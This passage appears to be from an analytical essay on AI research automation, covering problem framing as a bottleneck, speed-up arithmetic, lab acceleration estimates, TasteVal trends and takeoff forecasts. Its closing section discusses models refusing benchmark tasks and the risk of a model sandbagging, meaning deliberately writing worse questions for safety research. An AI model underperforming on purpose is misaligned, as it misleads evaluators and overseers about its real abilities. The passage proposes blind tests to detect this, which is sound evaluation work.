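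4. **Run a no-human condition.** The same model receives the same opening prompt many times, with nobody correcting, choosing or editing. If it often arrives at the question about females by itself, the researcher's later guidance wasn't necessary.

Together, these records let evaluators roughly divide the result between the person and the model. Suppose independent judges score questions out of 10, and their average scores over many projects are the invented figures below.

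| Version | Average score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with only the topic | 4.0 | |
| Model alone, with the researcher's opening prompt | 5.0 | 1.0 from the prompt |
| Researcher's pick from those outputs | 6.5 | 1.5 from choosing |
| Final question after corrections and editing | 7.5 | 1.0 from further guidance |

In this example, the researcher added 3.5 points to what the model could do from a topic alone. But the model's share may not be 4.0, because the researcher might have scored 7.0 without it. The framing the researcher wrote beforehand offers an easy way to estimate that score, though a separate group working without a model, like the one in Shin and colleagues' study of designers, is a better control. Writing a framing first may also make researchers hold on to it longer. To measure this effect, an evaluator could have a random half of the researchers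 skip this step and compare how often each half ends up with a question that the model proposed.

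## Using the results to forecast autonomous research

Forecasters want to know how much AI will speed up research and when research could continue without people. Problem framing affects these two forecasts differently. If people spend only a few hours a month choosing questions, they hardly slow a project down, but the project might be worthless without that work.

For the second forecast, *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines AI research as fully automated once firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its technical progress by less than 25%. A company whose models do 98% of the work could still fail this test if the other 2% is choosing what to work on.

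### The slowest step

Many forecasts of speed divide research into tasks and estimate how much faster each will get. The total then depends heavily on the tasks that AI does not speed up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times as fast it gets. If AI makes 90% of the work 20 times as fast and leaves 10% as it was, the total speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or 6.9. It can never exceed 10, because the slow part alone takes a tenth of the original time.

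The table applies this to framing. The second and third columns assume that framing takes as long as before.

| Share of effort spent on framing | Rest 20 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest 20 times and framing twice as fast | Limit if framing gets no faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.5 | 33.6 | 16.9 | 50 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

If framing takes 30% of the effort, better execution soon stops helping much. Even if it takes 10%, researchers gain more from framing twice as fast than from making everything else another five times faster. The true share of effort spent on framing is hard to measure, partly because people often think about one question while running experiments on another.

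The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks done in sequence, but people change what they do when execution takes less time. A researcher who once spent a month choosing between two questions may now try both. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applied similar reasoning to the coding output reported by Anthropic. If other work is a strict bottleneck, it limits the rise in total output, however fast coding gets. For example, if coding had taken half of everyone's time, output could at most double. A larger rise would suggest that the other work had sped up too, or that people were writing code they would once have skipped. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modeling assumptions.

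### Speed-ups inside a laboratory

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

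A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speed-up in three steps.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each had contributed half, algorithms alone would have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3, since the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
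2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's rough estimate.

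By the formula above, if researchers' work as a whole is 10 times as fast, the parts that AI has not sped up took at most 10% of their time before the speedup. So either framing was never a large part of the work at Anthropic, or AI is already helping with it. The evidence doesn't show which. The difference matters because a company whose staff still choose all the questions, in a few hours a week, would be very fast but not autonomous.

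There are also reasons to doubt the estimate. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that a staff survey on the use of models provided little evidence about risk. It cited the survey's sample size and wording, and earlier research in which people gave poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. In the newer assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check whether METR considered the choice of problems.

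Anthropic has also published a graph of how much of its research and development AI does at various levels of automation. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from it that AI could replace the company's human researchers in late 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gets a similar date for nearly full automation. But such extrapolations depend on the last tasks being no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Going from 90% to 99% automation would raise the limit on the total speed-up from 10 times to 100 times, and problem framing could well be in the final few percent.

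### Putting TasteVal's trend into a forecast

TasteVal compares models with experts at choosing and interpreting experiments. It gives forecasters a measured trend to use, where previously they relied on judgment. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that.

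They put this trend into the AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project uses to predict when AI will take over its own development. In this model, better research taste speeds up progress, and faster progress produces AI systems with better taste. If improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before, the group calls the result a taste-only singularity.

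One input to the model is how fast taste improves as general capability rises on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had chosen settings under which taste doubles about every 8 points on the index. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this with their own figure, 4.6 points, and ran 10,000 simulations.

| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
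|---|---|---|
| Chance of a takeoff driven by taste alone | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The difference is large, but it rests on an imprecise measurement. The 95% interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the 8 that Kokotajlo had already assumed. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

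Their calculation also assumes that the skills TasteVal leaves out, including choosing problems, improve as fast as the ones it measures. Suppose framing is half of research taste, so the overall multiplier is the geometric mean of a framing part and an experimental part. If framing didn't improve at all, taste would double every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo's settings imply. If framing improved at the rate TasteVal found for experiments before December 2025 (a doubling every 15.7 points), taste would double every 7.1 points, only slightly faster than Kokotajlo's settings imply. Most of the jump from 51% to 88% could therefore disappear even if TasteVal's measurements are correct.

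The tasks are another source of doubt. There are only eight, each runs on a single chip, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. Frontier research uses far more computing power, and its results can take much longer to judge, yet the calculation assumes that taste improves at the same rate in both settings.

Jaffe and Sherburn found the break in the trend by searching for the date that best divides the data. Their test accounted for this search, so the break is unlikely to be due to chance. But the faster trend covers less than a year, and the test doesn't show that it will last until 2028.

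The improvement in score that models achieve by the end of an attempt has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break in the trend. Over a year, this trend would mean a gain of about 1.8-fold, while the recent trend in the compute multiplier would mean a 16-fold gain.

Both trends can be right, because returns diminish. Late in an attempt, hours of extra computing may raise the score only slightly, so a model that does slightly better than the expert can appear to have saved a great deal of computing. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that saying AI is accelerating requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. A forecaster therefore has to decide which scale matters for the question.

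TasteVal also contains evidence of slower progress. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from simply guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the lowest error that random variation allows. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored smaller differences, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

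For a second forecast, Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI's improvement of its own algorithms would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues had left taste out of the model and estimated that AI was below the necessary threshold. With taste included, progress would sustain itself across most of the range they consider plausible for one key setting, the return to better researchers. This holds only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

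Both calculations are now out of date. In August, even the most aggressive settings of the AI Futures Model gave a chance of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues take METR's assessment of Anthropic to imply a speedup of that size, and all of them now expect AI researchers better than the best human teams to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A simple extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027. The surprise is a good reason to expect faster progress than the old settings implied, and also a reason to distrust the model's dates, which could be too early or too late.

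### Long tasks and judgment

The best-known measurement in this area is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the longest horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in another year.

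Longer tasks do not necessarily involve more framing. A seven-week project with a checkable answer still comes with its question and its standard for success, so it is at level 2, like a one-hour task. The time horizon therefore belongs in the s term of the bottleneck formula. It shows how fast such given work is becoming, but not what share of research is given work.

METR also tested tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to score. Designing an evaluation is much closer to framing, since the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and what a good result would look like. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical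 arguments.

This is some of the most direct evidence of a gap in framing among current models, though it has limits. METR's staff design evaluations professionally, so they may set a standard that many human researchers would also fail to meet. A count of useful designs can also hide progress, because a design that is nearly useful counts the same as a hopeless one. If a model produced a useful design 10% of the time, a test with 20 designs would find none about 12% of the time. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, and a yes-or-no standard might not show that improvement until late.

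### The mathematics results

Progress in solving problems is clearest in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the models did more than find counterexamples.

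These results are extraordinary, but they show almost nothing about whether models can pose problems. A problem gets into the top 100 because people thought of it, stated it precisely and kept returning to it. The same is true of other collections. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) notes that many of AI's greatest successes in mathematics were answers to questions from Paul Erdős, who was famous for posing them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 results OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 came from about 4,000 open problems it had given to its model.

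Some of this work does involve choosing new terms for an old question. The mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), calls two of OpenAI's solutions "deeply creative". They apply one of Sauer's own tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Recognizing that an idea applies to an unexpected problem is part of framing, but people still supplied the question and the standard for an answer.

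Researchers could measure how well models pose problems by counting how many of the problems most discussed by mathematicians came from models. This would take years, because new problems take time to collect mentions. A quicker test would be to mix conjectures from models with new ones from mathematicians, hide the source of each, and record which ones other mathematicians choose to work on.

The question may soon matter in practice. If the current pace continued, the remaining 68 problems in the top 100 would all be solved in about 13 months, though they may be harder than the ones already solved. A field that runs short of good open problems will need new ones, and posing them could become the slowest step.

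### The case that framing will not hold research back for long

The most relevant experiment is in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, tested each with about 30 minutes of training, and shared the results.

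For seven of the ten kinds of misbehavior, 28 experienced researchers also contributed 30 ideas, which the experimenters carried out as written. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, while people supplied about four ideas for each kind. If the quality of both sets of ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The greater number of attempts is partly a real advantage, though, since a laboratory can afford many more attempts by agents at about $4 an hour than by researchers at $150.

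The experimenters also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

This conclusion applies to the choice of method. People still chose the ten kinds of misbehavior and the three to five benchmarks that defined success on each, so the agents worked at level 2. When agents improved a model on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so the standard for an answer, which is part of the framing, helped determine whether the research produced anything useful.

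Search can also work when a model's questions are worse than people's. Suppose framing questions takes 10% of the effort and a model does the rest at 20 times human speed. If people do all the framing, research is 6.9 times as fast as it would be without the model. If the model does the framing too, at the same speed, research is 20 times as fast. The laboratory would then produce more value overall if the model's questions were worth, on average, more than 6.9/20, or about 34%, as much as people's. If framing takes only 2% of the effort, the threshold is 72%. This assumes that many modest results can add up to one important result, which is truer of improving a training method than of founding a new field.

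Training could also close some of the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn note that developers may not yet be training models for experimental taste directly, so the gains so far could be a side effect of general improvement. Simple measures may also increase variety. When Chen and colleagues made agents discard any method that a model judge rated as not novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. A model gave these scores, so they may not reflect what an expert would consider new.

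### The case that it will

The main argument on the other side is that models have improved fastest where a program can check their answers. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review, in its account of the METR results, gave choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train for, because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more open-ended tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

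Chen and colleagues' agents learned within about an hour whether a method worked, but a laboratory that picks a research question may need two years to learn whether it was a good choice. In that time it could run more than 17,000 one-hour tests one after another. Training on early signs of success, such as reviewers' opinions, would be quicker, but reviewers' opinions of proposals have predicted project outcomes poorly.

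Expert labels are also noisy. If two raters make independent mistakes equally often and agree on a share a of pairs, the information in each label is roughly proportional to 2a − 1. In the TASTE study of research proposals, agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% after discussion among confident raters. A label at 53% agreement therefore carries about a sixth as much information as one at 68%. A developer can make up for this noise by collecting more labels, but more labels can't correct a preference that all the raters share, such as a liking for familiar questions.

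Similar outputs weaken the argument from search, because choosing among many proposals helps little when most repeat the same few questions. Thousands of agents might explore one set of related questions thoroughly and leave others untouched. The agents in the misbehavior experiment kept improving even though the variety of their ideas stayed flat or declined slightly. But they all had a fixed target, and variety probably matters more when nobody knows which target is right.

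Few forecasters give a separate estimate for framing, so their disagreement shows mainly in predictions about the whole process. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several prominent people have moved toward shorter timelines since METR's assessment of Anthropic, though many skeptics remain.

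The evidence favors separate forecasts for two kinds of research. In fields with quick, reliable measures of success, search and training will probably soon make up for weak problem framing, and may already be doing so in parts of AI research. Where researchers have to decide what success means, METR's failed evaluation designs are a better guide than the time horizon. A forecaster who wants to give a single date should say how much of the research is of each kind.

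### Ability and willingness

A forecast also assumes that models will do their best. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, so scores can depend on willingness as well as ability. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. When they scored every model on the other seven tasks, the two models' multipliers barely changed.

A model that underperformed without saying so would be harder to handle, because an evaluator would mistake its low score for a lack of ability.

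Framing is especially vulnerable to this problem because a dull question looks much like an honest attempt. An evaluator could check by giving a model the same level 1 brief many times with different stated purposes, such as making AI more capable or making it safer, and having people who don't know the purpose rate the questions the model writes. If the questions are worse when the stated purpose is safety research, a forecast based on the model's other work will overestimate how much it can contribute to making AI safe.
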